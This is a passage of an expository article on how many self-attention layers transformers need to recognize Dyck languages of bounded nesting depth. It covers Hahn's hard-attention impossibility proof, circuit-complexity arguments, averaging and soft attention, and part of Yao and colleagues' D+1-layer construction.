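# Recognizing nested brackets of bounded depth with self-attention, and how many layers it takes

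## The language, the network and the task

A Dyck language, named after the German mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of bracket strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of its own type and no two pairs cross. Arithmetic expressions, computer programs and sentences with clauses inside clauses all contain this kind of nesting, and a Dyck language represents only the nesting. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, processes its input symbols in parallel through a fixed series of layers. How many layers it needs to check that brackets nest correctly is a mathematical question, because both the language and the network have exact definitions.

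Brackets also matter to theorists because Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1959 that every context-free language can be built from a Dyck language. A context-free language is one whose grammar rewrites single symbols regardless of their neighbours, and most programming-language syntax is close to this. The construction keeps only the bracket strings that pass a finite-memory test, then replaces each bracket with a fixed piece of text, which may be empty.

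### Brackets and nesting depth

Dyck-k is the Dyck language with k types of bracket, and so with 2k symbols. Its grammar has one variable, X, and these rules, where ε stands for the empty string:

X → ε
X → ⟨ᵢ X ⟩ᵢ X, for each type i from 1 to k

Dyck-2 has two types of brackets, here round and square. To produce `([])`, the grammar rewrites X as `(X)X`, rewrites the X inside the round brackets as `[X]X`, and erases every remaining X.

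An equivalent definition of the language uses a stack. A recognizer scans the string from left to right, puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and at each closing bracket removes the top one and compares the two types. The string belongs to Dyck-k if no comparison fails, the stack is never empty when a closing bracket arrives, and it is empty at the end.

The height of the pile after i symbols is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far:

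d(w₁…wᵢ) = opens(w₁…wᵢ) − closes(w₁…wᵢ)

The nesting depth of a string is the largest value that d reaches. Dyck-(k,D) is the set of strings in Dyck-k whose nesting depth is at most D. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, introduced this bounded version, partly because human sentences rarely nest far. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, then took it to transformers. Some strings over two bracket types, with D = 2:

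| String | d after each symbol | In Dyck-2? | In Dyck-(2,2)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([])[]` | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
| `([()])` | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 | yes | no: three open at once |
| `([)]` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | no: the pairs cross | no |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | no: one bracket stays open | no |
| `)(` | −1, 0 | no: nothing to close | no |

With a single bracket type, a recognizer only has to count, checking that the depth d stays between 0 and D and ends at 0. With two or more types, it also has to check that each closing bracket matches the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, which may be thousands of symbols back. The string `([)]` has the right counts but fails this check, because `)` arrives while `[` is still open.

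### The automaton and its size

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is in one of finitely many states at each step. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol, and the automaton accepts the string if it finishes in one of the designated states. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognizes it. Dyck-k is not regular, because a string can open any number of brackets before closing them, and each different sequence of unclosed brackets needs its own state.

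Capping the nesting depth at D leaves only finitely many possible stacks of unclosed brackets, so Dyck-(k,D) is regular. In Hewitt and colleagues' automaton, each of these stacks is a state. An opening bracket is added to the stack if the stack holds fewer than D brackets. A closing bracket removes the top bracket if their types match. Any other bracket sends the automaton to a reject state that it cannot leave. The automaton starts with an empty stack and accepts only if it ends with one.

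There is one pile of height 0, there are k of height 1, k² of height 2, and so on up to k^D, so for k ≥ 2 the number of piles is

1 + k + k² + … + k^D = (k^(D+1) − 1)/(k − 1)

and the reject state adds one more. (Hewitt and colleagues give k^(D+1) − 1, which is exact for k = 2 and too high for larger k.) No smaller automaton will do. Take two different piles and the sequence of closing brackets that exactly empties one of them. After the other pile that sequence produces an invalid string, so an automaton that merged the two states would misjudge one of the two strings.

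For k = 2 and D = 3, the formula gives 15. For k = 8 and D = 10, the language used in Yao and colleagues' most detailed experiments, it gives 1,227,133,513.

Only 31 bits are needed to label every one of those states. Hewitt and colleagues used this fact for recurrent networks, an older design that reads symbol by symbol and updates a memory vector as it goes. Their simple recurrent network needs 6D⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2D memory units, which comes to 160 for k = 8 and D = 10, while a textbook translation of the automaton would use roughly one unit per state. A transformer doesn't carry a memory vector along the string. It has to compute the relevant part of the pile at every position in parallel, in a number of steps that stays the same however long the string is.

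### Inside one transformer layer

The network turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the width of the network. It adds a position encoding to that vector to mark the symbol's place in the string. Each layer then replaces the n vectors of an n-symbol string with n new ones, using a self-attention block followed by a feed-forward network.

Self-attention is the only part that moves information between positions. In one attention head, each position multiplies its vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length. A weighting function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output of the head at position i is the weighted sum of the values:

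outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · valueⱼ

A layer usually has several heads with separate matrices, so that a position can fetch different things from different places at once.

The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, and applies a second matrix and constant vector. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) shows that one such network can compute any true-or-false function of m bits if it may use up to 2^m intermediate units. So once attention has brought the few relevant bits to a position, the same layer can apply any fixed logical rule to them. But passing information from position B to A and then from A to C takes more than one layer, which is why the number of layers matters.

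A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so a layer can add new information while keeping what was already there. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales the result. Engineers added it to make training stable, and many theoretical papers leave it out. But Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it can drastically change what a network can compute, depending on how it is modeled.

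Masking restricts a head to positions on one side of the current position. Under future masking, position i attends only to itself and earlier positions. Under past masking, it attends only to itself and later positions. Strict masking also excludes i. A network that generates text one symbol at a time has to use future masking because the later symbols do not exist yet. A recognizer is given the whole string, so it can combine heads that use future masking with heads that use past masking.

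A transformer with no masks or position encodings cannot detect the order of its input symbols. The strings `()()` and `)(()` contain the same number of each symbol and both end in `)`, so the network would compute identical vectors at their final positions and classify them the same way, although only `()()` is valid. The original transformer encoded positions with sines and cosines of different frequencies. Theorists often prefer a single number such as i/n, the position divided by the string's length.

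### Hard, averaging hard and soft attention

Theoretical results differ most in the function that turns scores into weights. Suppose a head can attend to four positions, with scores 2, 5, 5 and 1 and values 10, 20, 40 and 80.

| Attention | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, ties to the left | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 20 |
| Hard, ties to the right | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 40 |
| Averaging hard | 0, ½, ½, 0 | 30 |
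| Soft | 0.024, 0.484, 0.484, 0.009 | 29.96 |

Hard attention copies only from the position with the highest score and needs a fixed rule to break ties. Averaging hard attention divides its weight equally among all positions that share the highest score. Soft attention uses the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, so every position that the mask allows receives some weight. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta abbreviates the three as UHAT, AHAT and SMAT. Only soft attention is widely used in practice.

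Larger gaps between scores bring soft attention closer to averaging hard attention. Multiplying the four scores by ten brings the soft output within about a trillionth of 30. The output will not approach 20 or 40 however large the factor, because the tied scores stay tied. To imitate hard attention, a soft head needs a small extra term in its scores that favours one side.

Long strings cause a different difficulty, because soft attention gives some weight to every position. If one position scores 5 and a thousand others score 2, the favoured position receives only about 2 percent of the weight, while hard attention would still copy from it alone. A soft-attention design for inputs of every length therefore has to make its score gaps grow with the input length or make use of the averaging.

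Researchers study hard attention, which nobody deploys, largely because it allows exact proofs. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, call it a stepping stone towards real transformers and point out that trained networks often concentrate their attention on very few positions.

### Recognition and generation

A transformer can handle a language in two ways, and layer counts for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

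In recognition, the network reads a whole string w and outputs a verdict g(w), usually computed from the vector at the last position. It recognizes the language L if

L = { w : g(w) = 1 }

so it must accept every string in L and reject every string outside it.

In generation, the network reads a prefix and outputs a probability for each possible next symbol, including an end marker. Write f(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) for the probability of the i-th symbol given the ones before it. Following Hewitt and colleagues, the network generates L if there is a threshold ε > 0 for which

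L = { w : f(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ≥ ε for every i }

where each w finishes with the end marker. In Dyck-(2,2), the prefix `([` has one legal continuation, `]`, because the cap rules out a third opening bracket. After `()` there are three: either opening bracket, or the end. At most k + 1 symbols are ever legal, so a network that divides its probability equally among them passes with ε = 1/(k + 1). The threshold applies to single symbols because the probability of a whole string tends to zero as strings get longer, whatever the network does.

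The definition puts no condition on the network's output after a prefix that is already invalid. For example, if the network gives `)` a probability below ε as the first symbol, every string that starts with `)` is excluded, whatever the later probabilities are. A generator can therefore be designed as if every prefix were valid, and its output after an invalid prefix can be arbitrary. A recognizer, however, has to detect an error anywhere in the string and pass that information to the position where it outputs its decision.

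The smallest case, Dyck-(1,1), shows that a network may be able to generate a language but not recognize it. The language contains the empty string, `()`, `()()`, `()()()` and so on. A network can generate it without attention by looking only at the latest symbol. After `(` comes `)`, and after `)` or at the start comes either `(` or the end. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proves that two kinds of future-masked transformer without position encodings can generate this language but cannot recognize it. One has soft attention with fixed precision (a fixed number of bits for each stored number), and the other has hard attention with ties to the left. As recognizers, neither can detect the immediate repetition of a symbol, so if they accept `()` they also accept `(()`, which is not in the language. The same paper shows that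 transformers with hard attention, strict future masking and ties to the right can generate exactly the languages they can recognize.

Experiments and theorems often concern different tasks. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that many studies test next-symbol prediction or a similar task and then draw conclusions about recognition. Work on bounded brackets also uses such tasks. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), for instance, trains its networks on Dyck-(k,D) by next-token prediction, so high accuracy there is evidence about generation rather than recognition.

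### The question

For given k and D, how many layers does a transformer need to recognize Dyck-(k,D), and what width and precision does it need with that many layers, if the same network must handle inputs of every length?

The last condition matters most because it means that the number of layers and the learned weights may depend on k and D but not on the input length n. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) observe in the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that a maximum length would make every language finite and erase most of the distinctions between language classes. Real models do have a maximum, but it keeps growing; their example is GPT-4 Turbo, with 128,000 tokens.

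Some dependence on n is hard to avoid, and *The Transformer Cookbook* allows it in the position encodings and the precision. Giving each of n positions a distinct label takes only about log₂ n bits, or 17 bits for 128,000 positions. The complexity of the position encodings still needs a limit, because without one they could contain the answers to problems that no computer can solve. An encoding like i/n is safe because it takes one division to compute.

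The question also has to include the depth limit D, because no fixed number of hard-attention layers is enough to recognize Dyck-k without a depth limit, even when k = 1.

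## Why hard attention needs a limit on nesting depth

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved this impossibility by fixing a few input symbols so that the network's output depends on very few of the others. Because a hard-attention head copies from a single position, these symbols can be chosen for a given network so that its heads copy them whatever the rest of the string contains. But reversing any one bracket in a valid string of Dyck-1 makes the string invalid, so a network whose output doesn't depend on every bracket must misclassify some strings.

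### The theorem

Hahn works with templates, which he calls restrictions. A template for strings of length n fixes the symbols at some positions and leaves the others free. If * marks a free position, the template `(*)*` covers four strings: `(()(`, `(())`, `())(` and `()))`.

Take any hard-attention transformer and any fraction C between 0 and 1. Hahn's theorem states that there is a number c such that, for every sufficiently large n, some template

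- leaves at least Cn positions free, and
- makes the network's answer depend on at most c of the free symbols.

The number c does not grow with n. Suppose C = 0.9, c = 1,000, and an input of a million symbols is long enough for the theorem to apply. The template then fixes at most 100,000 symbols, and at least 899,000 of the others have no effect on the network's output.

The theorem assumes very little about the network, which may store numbers with unlimited precision, have weights of any size, and use any function in place of the feed-forward network. Only the numbers of layers and heads have to stay the same for all n. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), the result covers networks without masks whose heads break ties to the left. Hahn notes that his argument also works for other tie-breaking rules. Adding a mask does not avoid the limit either, because an unmasked network can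 imitate a mask by using position encodings that give very low scores to the positions the mask would hide (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*).

### Removing one layer at a time

The number of symbols needed to capture a head depends on what the head attends to. A head that attends to the position just before its own needs none, since it depends on only one symbol anyway. A head that attends to the leftmost `)` needs one, because a `)` planted at position 1 is the leftmost for every position. A head that attends to the nearest `)` on its left needs more, because each planted `)` is the nearest only for positions shortly after it. Planting `)` at every twentieth position makes this head depend on at most 19 free symbols at any position. This fixes 5 percent of the string, so the number of planted symbols grows with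 n while the fraction stays small.

Hahn has to capture every head at every position, whatever its scoring rule. He begins with the bottom layer and supposes that each vector entering it depends on at most c free symbols. At the start, c = 1 because each vector encodes one symbol and its position.

The first step is a counting argument. Each of the n incoming vectors depends on at most c symbols, so there are at most cn pairs of a vector and a symbol that influences it. Therefore only a small fraction of the symbols can influence many vectors. Hahn fixes those symbols arbitrarily, and every symbol that is still free then influences only a bounded number of vectors.

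With a two-symbol alphabet, the vector at a given position has at most 2^c possible values, so a head at that position has at most 2^c possible queries. For each query, Hahn ranks all positions by the highest score each could reach under any filling of the free symbols. From the top of this ranking he picks m candidates, each with a free symbol of its own that influences none of the other candidates. If the template makes at least one candidate reach its highest possible score, the head can never copy from a position ranked below that candidate. For that query, the head then depends on at most cm free symbols.

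Hahn next uses the pigeonhole principle to deal with any vectors that are candidates for many heads. Such a vector has at most 2^c values, so at least one value is top-scoring for a 1/2^c share of those heads. Giving the vector that value fixes at most c symbols and captures many heads. There are at most 2^c·H·n combinations of head, position and query to capture, where H is the number of heads per layer, so Hahn needs this step at most 2^c·n/m times. A large m keeps the number of symbols fixed this way to a small fraction of the string.

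For the remaining heads, he randomly fixes each free symbol as `(` or `)` with a small total probability q and otherwise leaves it free. A given candidate reaches its top score with probability at least (q/2)^c, so the chance that all m candidates miss falls exponentially as m grows. This does not finish the proof, because the number of remaining heads grows with n while m stays constant. In a long string, all m candidates will almost certainly miss for at least one head.

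The Lovász Local Lemma, a result from probability theory, solves this problem. Suppose each event in a collection of bad events depends on only a few of the others. If each event's probability is small enough relative to the number of others it depends on, there is a positive probability that none of them happens, however many there are. For example, a million events with a probability of 1 percent each can all be avoided at once if each depends on at most 30 others, although on average 10,000 of them occur. Here a bad event is a head that escapes for some query. Because of the earlier steps, the number of other events it depends on grows only like m², while its probability falls exponentially in m, so the lemma applies for large m. Hahn also uses a Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for sums of independent random choices, to rule out fixing too many symbols. A template that captures every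 head therefore exists, even though a random draw would almost never find it.

After this, each vector leaving the layer depends on at most

c · (2^c · m · H + 1)

free symbols: cm for each of 2^c queries in each of H heads, plus c through the residual connection. Hahn can now delete the layer's attention and treat these vectors as the inputs of the next layer. He repeats the procedure until no attention is left, at which point the answer depends on a bounded number of symbols. To keep 90 percent of the string free in a three-layer network, each round may use up about 3.5 percent of the free symbols.

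The bound grows very fast with the number of layers. With one head and m = 10, which is far less than the proof requires, it is 21 after one layer and about 440 million after two. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of the length at which a particular network starts to fail. Hahn rules out a single network that works for all lengths, but he stresses that for any maximum length, some transformer handles all shorter strings perfectly.

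Amiri and colleagues strengthened the theorem in two ways. Their version works for any finite alphabet, and a single template limits the dependence of every vector in the network, not only the last one. They needed this for transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a transformer with hard attention must write a number of steps proportional to n to solve PARITY, the task of deciding whether a bit string has an even or odd number of 1s.

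### A string of 100 brackets

To apply the theorem to Dyck-1, Hahn has to rule out templates for which every filling is invalid, because a network that always answers "no" would be right on them. A template with `)` at position 1 is one example. He therefore fixes the first fifth of the string to `(` and the last fifth to `)` before fixing symbols in the middle to capture the heads' attention.

For n = 100 this means 20 opening brackets, 60 positions in the middle and 20 closing brackets. Suppose that capturing the heads takes 6 of the middle positions, and that all 6 happen to be `)`. A valid string still fits the template:

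| Part of the string | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, start | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed, middle | 0 | 6 |
| Free, middle | 30 | 24 |
| Fixed, end | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

If the 30 free opening brackets come before the 24 free closing ones, the number of unclosed brackets is 20 when the middle begins, never falls below 14, and is 20 again when the middle ends. The last 20 brackets bring it to zero, so the string is valid.

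Suppose the network's answer depends on only 10 of the 54 free symbols. If we reverse one of the other 44, from `(` to `)` or vice versa, the totals become 49 and 51 and the string is no longer valid. The network still gives the same answer, so it is wrong about one of the two strings. A real network's c would be far larger than 10, but the same argument works once n is large enough, because the number of free symbols grows with n and c does not.

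Dyck-2 is at least as hard to recognize as Dyck-1, because a recognizer for Dyck-2 also recognizes Dyck-1 when given only round brackets. The same holds for any larger number of bracket types.

The argument shows that misjudged strings exist and how to build them, but it doesn't estimate how often they would occur in ordinary data.

Hahn also states more generally that no hard-attention transformer recognizes a language if, for some fraction of the string, fixing that many symbols can never force the string into or out of the language. After applying the theorem, one can fix the last c symbols too, and the network then gives the same answer however the remaining symbols are filled in. PARITY meets this condition because a single free bit can still change the answer. Dyck-1 meets it only inside the template with the 20 opening and 20 closing brackets, since otherwise one `)` at the start forces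 the string out of the language.

Hard attention can recognize some languages with unlimited nesting depth. Hahn describes a hard-attention recognizer for strings of n a's followed by n b's, which written in brackets are `()`, `(())`, `((()))` and so on. One head finds the length of the string, and another looks for a `)` in the first half or a `(` in the second. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) gives a recognizer for palindromes, whose matching pairs are nested just as deeply, using two layers of one head each. In both languages a symbol's position determines the position of its partner, and one wrong symbol is enough to reject the string. In Dyck-1, by contrast, the position of a bracket's partner depends on all the brackets in between.

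### What a cap on nesting changes

Hahn's template starts with 20 opening brackets, so with a cap of D = 10 it exceeds the allowed depth at the eleventh symbol. Every filling is therefore outside Dyck-(1,10), and the network can correctly answer "no" to all of them.

The argument still fails if the string starts with fewer opening brackets, because the symbols that capture the heads cause the same problem. Any string with D + 1 opening brackets in a row must be rejected, wherever they occur and whatever their types. In Hahn's random step, 11 given neighbouring positions all become `(` with probability (q/2)^11. This probability is tiny but does not depend on n, so a long enough string will almost certainly contain such a run. In Dyck-1, by contrast, the 20 brackets at the start leave room for the planted symbols, and this margin grows in proportion to n.

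Yao and colleagues' recognizer with D + 1 hard-attention layers shows that recognizing Dyck-(k,D) is possible, which the failure of the impossibility proof does not show by itself. The recognizer also means that no cleverer template could make that proof work here.

### A second proof, through Boolean circuits

Hao and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Dyck-k by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. A problem is in the class AC0 if it has a circuit for each input length n, the size of these circuits grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and the longest path from an input to the output stays below a fixed number of gates for every n.

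Every language a hard-attention transformer recognizes is in AC0. The proof starts by rewriting the network so that each vector is a record of everything that went into it. The initial record at position i consists of the symbol there, i, and the input length n. Each layer adds the records its H heads fetch, making a record H + 1 times as long. Because the number of layers is fixed, the length stays proportional to log n bits. Only the order of the attention scores matters, so whole-number ranks of similar length can replace them.

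A function of c·log₂ n bits has at most n^c possible inputs, so a polynomial-size circuit can compute it by listing them all, with at most three gates on any path. Circuits of this kind compute the attention scores and the final answer. To find the position a head copies from, the circuit compares all pairs of scores at once, uses AND gates to mark the positions with the highest score, and keeps the leftmost. Each transformer layer adds a constant number of gates to the longest path, and the number of layers is fixed, so the complete circuit is in AC0.

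It remains to show that Dyck-1 is outside AC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that no AC0 circuit can decide whether a bit string has equally many 0s and 1s. Hao and colleagues turn that problem into Dyck-1 by writing each 0 as `(` and each 1 as `)`, then adding n opening brackets before the n symbols and n closing brackets after them. For example, `))((` becomes `((((` `))((` `))))`, which is valid. The added opening brackets keep the number of open brackets from falling below zero, so the padded string is valid exactly when the original has equally many 0s and 1s. An AC0 circuit for Dyck-1 would therefore solve a problem that has no AC0 circuit. This padding plays the same role as Hahn's 20 brackets on either side, and a cap on nesting rules out both.

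Hahn's templates also come from circuit theory, where Furst and colleagues used them to prove that certain circuits cannot compute PARITY. Hahn needed a new way to find suitable templates because the earlier methods did not seem to extend to networks that compute with real numbers.

Amiri and colleagues show that a constant number of hard-attention layers can express a regular language exactly when the language is in AC0. Their definition allows a different network for each input length, with a width that may grow, so the result does not guarantee a single network that recognizes the language at all lengths. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) lists Dyck-(k,D) among the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that one can write with union, concatenation and complement but without a repetition operator. All star-free languages are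 in AC0, so a constant number of layers is enough for Dyck-(k,D) under this definition.

### Averaging hard attention can count

Both proofs depend on each head copying from only one position. With averaging hard attention, however, two layers are enough to recognize Dyck-1. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues present such a network, based on earlier work by Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues. The network uses future masking and no layer normalization.

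The network represents `(` as +1 and `)` as −1. A head in the first layer gives every position the same score, so at position i it averages the first i values to get d/i, where d is again the number of opening minus closing brackets so far. The feed-forward network then computes an error, max(0, −d/i), which is positive only if some closing bracket has no matching opening bracket. The second layer averages the errors. The string is valid if the final average error and the final d/i are both zero.

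For the invalid string `())(`:

| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| d/i | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average error so far | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

The counts balance at the end, but the average error is 1/12 instead of zero because a bracket is misplaced. In a string of length n, this error can be as small as about 1/n², and the last step has to distinguish it from zero. Yang and colleagues note that either the network's parameters must depend on n or something outside the network must make this check.

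Planted symbols cannot take all the attention of a head of this kind, because it still averages over all the other symbols. The circuit proof also fails because, as Hao and colleagues explain, a head can average over any subset of positions. The number of possible values therefore grows exponentially, and log n bits are too few to record them.

Real transformers can average in this way. Altabaa and colleagues trained small soft-attention transformers to decide which of two bits is in the majority, a problem outside AC0. The networks trained on strings of up to 32 bits and still succeeded on much longer ones. So the hard-attention limit on Dyck-1 does not apply to networks that can count by averaging. Counting alone is not enough to recognize Dyck-2, however, because it does not detect crossed pairs.

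### Soft attention loses confidence, not accuracy

Hahn separately shows that, with soft attention, changing one symbol of an n-symbol string, other than the last, changes the final vector by at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the network's weights but not on n.

Soft attention spreads its weight over all positions. If all scores are between −A and A, no position receives a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). For A = 1, that is about 7.4 percent when n = 101 and 0.074 percent when n = 10,001. In the first layer, then, changing a symbol alters the vector at its own position by a constant amount but every other vector by only O(1/n). In the next layer, the large change reaches each other position with a weight of O(1/n), and the changes from everywhere else are already of size O(1/n). The attention weights also shift, with an effect of the same order. With a fixed number of layers, the constant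 grows, but the change at every other position remains O(1/n).

Hahn uses this to bound cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answers. It is 1 bit for a guess between two equally likely answers and 0 for certainty about the right one. He draws random strings from a grammar for Dyck-2 and has the network predict the next symbol. With a probability that does not vanish as n grows, the prefix ends in a closing bracket, an earlier bracket is still open, and the next symbol closes it. Changing the type of that open bracket reverses the correct choice between `)` and `]`, but changes the network's final vector by only O(1/n). In long strings the network therefore does no better than chance on this choice, and its cross-entropy stays above the optimum by a fixed amount.

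This does not limit accuracy, because a network can be right every time by a tiny margin. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built such a network for PARITY, with two soft-attention layers and a position encoding that contains i/n. With one of its constants set to 1, the probability it assigns to "odd" for a string of length 100 is about 0.50004 if the number of 1s is odd and 0.49996 if it is even. It classifies strings of every length correctly, but its cross-entropy approaches 1 bit as the strings get longer.

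Hahn says he did not try to bound accuracy because a proof that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate all Boolean formulas would separate the circuit classes TC0 and NC1, which was a long-standing open problem. Altabaa and colleagues still treat that separation as a conjecture.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one soft-attention layer cannot compute PARITY, so two is the minimum. The proof uses average sensitivity, the average number of bits in a random string that would each change the answer if flipped. This is n for PARITY, but for a function computed by one layer it can grow only slightly faster than √n. Average sensitivity does not show how hard Dyck-1 is, because nearly all random bracket strings are invalid and stay invalid after one change. At n = 100, the average for Dyck-1 is only about 0.3. Hahn's templates pick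 out the unusual strings in which every bracket matters.

The O(1/n) bound requires bounded position encodings and operations in which a small change in the input causes at most a proportional change in the output. Layer normalization can violate the second condition, because dividing by the standard deviation turns (s, −s) into (1, −1) for any positive s, however small. Chiang and Cholak use this to bring the cross-entropy of any recognizer with such normalization as close to zero as they like, by adding one layer. But software adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁵, the normalization cannot magnify a vector by more than about 316. In Chiang and Cholak's experiments, cross-entropy with such a constant was lower than without normalization but still grew with n.

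Making attention scores grow with n also gets around the bound. Chiang and Cholak propose multiplying the scores by the natural logarithm of n. If a head scores the first symbol of a 100-symbol string 2 points above the rest, the multiplication raises that symbol's share of the weight from about 7 percent to 99 percent. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, conclude that the O(1/n) bound underestimates transformers, which learn to report a string's first bit well even though the bound suggests they should struggle.

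Soft attention still faces this difficulty when nesting is capped. In a string that starts with `(` followed by a long series of `[]` pairs, the nesting depth is only 2, but the type of the first bracket determines whether `)` or `]` may come next. To give confident answers at every length, a soft-attention network for Dyck-(k,D) needs layer normalization, growing scores or unbounded position encodings. The soft-attention network of Yao and colleagues that generates Dyck-k without a depth cap relies on layer normalization and a special position encoding.

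## Building a recognizer with D + 1 hard-attention layers

Deleting an adjacent pair of matching brackets never changes whether a string is valid. Deleting every such pair at once turns `([()]())` into `([])`, a second round of deletion leaves `()`, and a third leaves the empty string. Each round removes one level of nesting, so D rounds empty every string in Dyck-(k,D) and no other string. Yao and colleagues' recognizer does this with hard attention. Each of its first D layers performs one round, and layer D + 1 checks whether any bracket remains.

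A transformer cannot shorten its input, so instead of deleting matched brackets, the network marks them and its attention heads skip them. This procedure works only if the nesting depth is bounded. Without a bound, a string of n/2 opening brackets followed by their n/2 partners needs n/2 successive deletions, and no fixed number of layers can perform them for every n.

The formulas below follow the March 2023 revision of the paper by Yao and colleagues. They need two corrections before a network built from them works.

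### What each position stores

The network reads the string between a start token and an end token, so eight brackets take up n = 10 positions. Position i stores these entries:

| Entry | Meaning | Changes between layers? |
|---|---|---|
| tᵢ | type of bracket, written in ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits | no |
| bᵢ | 1 for the start and end tokens, 0 for brackets | no |
| oᵢ | 1 for an opening bracket or the start token, 0 for a closing bracket or the end token | no |
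| i/n | position | no |
| mᵢ | matched bit, 0 at first | yes |
| eᵢ | error bit, 0 at first | yes |

We add the boundary bit bᵢ to the construction of Yao and colleagues, who use the type bits to identify the start and end tokens as well as the bracket types. When k is a power of two, the bracket types use every code of ⌈log₂ k⌉ bits, so none is left for the start and end tokens. With k = 8, for example, the eight bracket types use all eight three-bit codes. Both tokens can have zeros as their type bits because bᵢ distinguishes them from brackets.

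The heads also need the same query at every position. If the query matrix has no added constant, the vector needs one more entry that always equals 1.

### Finding the nearest unmatched bracket

Each of the first D layers has three heads. One copies the position's own vector, which a residual connection can do instead. The other two find the nearest unmatched neighbour on either side. Their query is always 1, so the score depends only on the position j that a head might copy from:

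left head: j/n − mⱼ, for j < i
right head: 1 − j/n − mⱼ, for j > i

The left head uses strict future masking and the right head strict past masking. The masks have to be strict because an unmatched bracket would otherwise give the highest score to itself.

For the left head, an unmatched position j scores j/n, which is positive and increases as j approaches i from the left. A matched position scores j/n − 1, which is negative for every j the mask allows. The nearest unmatched position therefore scores highest. For the right head, an unmatched position scores 1 − j/n, which is at least zero and increases as j approaches i from the right, and a matched position scores −j/n.

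Here are the left head's scores at position 9 of `([()]())`, in the second round, after the first round has matched positions 4, 5, 7 and 8:

| j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `(` | `)` |
| mⱼ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The head skips positions 7 and 8 and copies from position 6.

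Two positions can never tie. For their scores to be equal, either j would have to be the same or the two values of j would have to differ by exactly n, and no two positions are that far apart. The rule for breaking ties therefore makes no difference in these layers, and averaging hard attention gives the same result as hard attention. (With a suitable tie-breaking rule, heads can even find the nearest unmatched bracket without position numbers, as Yang and colleagues show in their paper on masked hard attention.)

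The left head has nothing to copy at position 1, and the right head has nothing to copy at position n, so a program can return zeros there. These zeros never affect the result because the start token uses only its right neighbour and the end token uses only its left one.

### Updating the two bits

Write L and R for the positions that the left and right heads find. Let s_L be 1 if position L has the same type and boundary bits as position i, and 0 otherwise, and define s_R in the same way. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the feed-forward network computes

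mᵢ′ = mᵢ ∨ (oᵢ ∧ ¬o_R ∧ s_R) ∨ (¬oᵢ ∧ o_L ∧ s_L)

eᵢ′ = eᵢ ∨ (¬mᵢ ∧ oᵢ ∧ ¬o_R ∧ ¬s_R) ∨ (¬mᵢ ∧ ¬oᵢ ∧ o_L ∧ ¬s_L)

An opening bracket uses only its right neighbour. If that neighbour is a closing bracket of the same type, the two match. If it is a closing bracket of another type, the string contains an error. If it is another opening bracket, some inner pair has not cancelled yet, so nothing changes. A closing bracket applies the same rule to its left neighbour, with the roles of opening and closing brackets swapped.

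The two brackets of a pair always match in the same round. If R is the nearest unmatched position to the right of i, no unmatched position lies between them, so i is also the nearest unmatched position to the left of R.

The first repair is the condition ¬mᵢ in the second formula. The printed formula lacks it, so brackets that are already matched still produce errors. In `[()]`, the two round brackets match in round one. In round two, the nearest unmatched position to the right of `(` is `]`, a closing bracket of a different type, so the printed formula sets the error bit of `(`. The same happens to `)` because of `[`. The square brackets match correctly in that round, but the network rejects the string because of the two false errors. With ¬mᵢ included, the formula can set the error bit only for an unmatched bracket.

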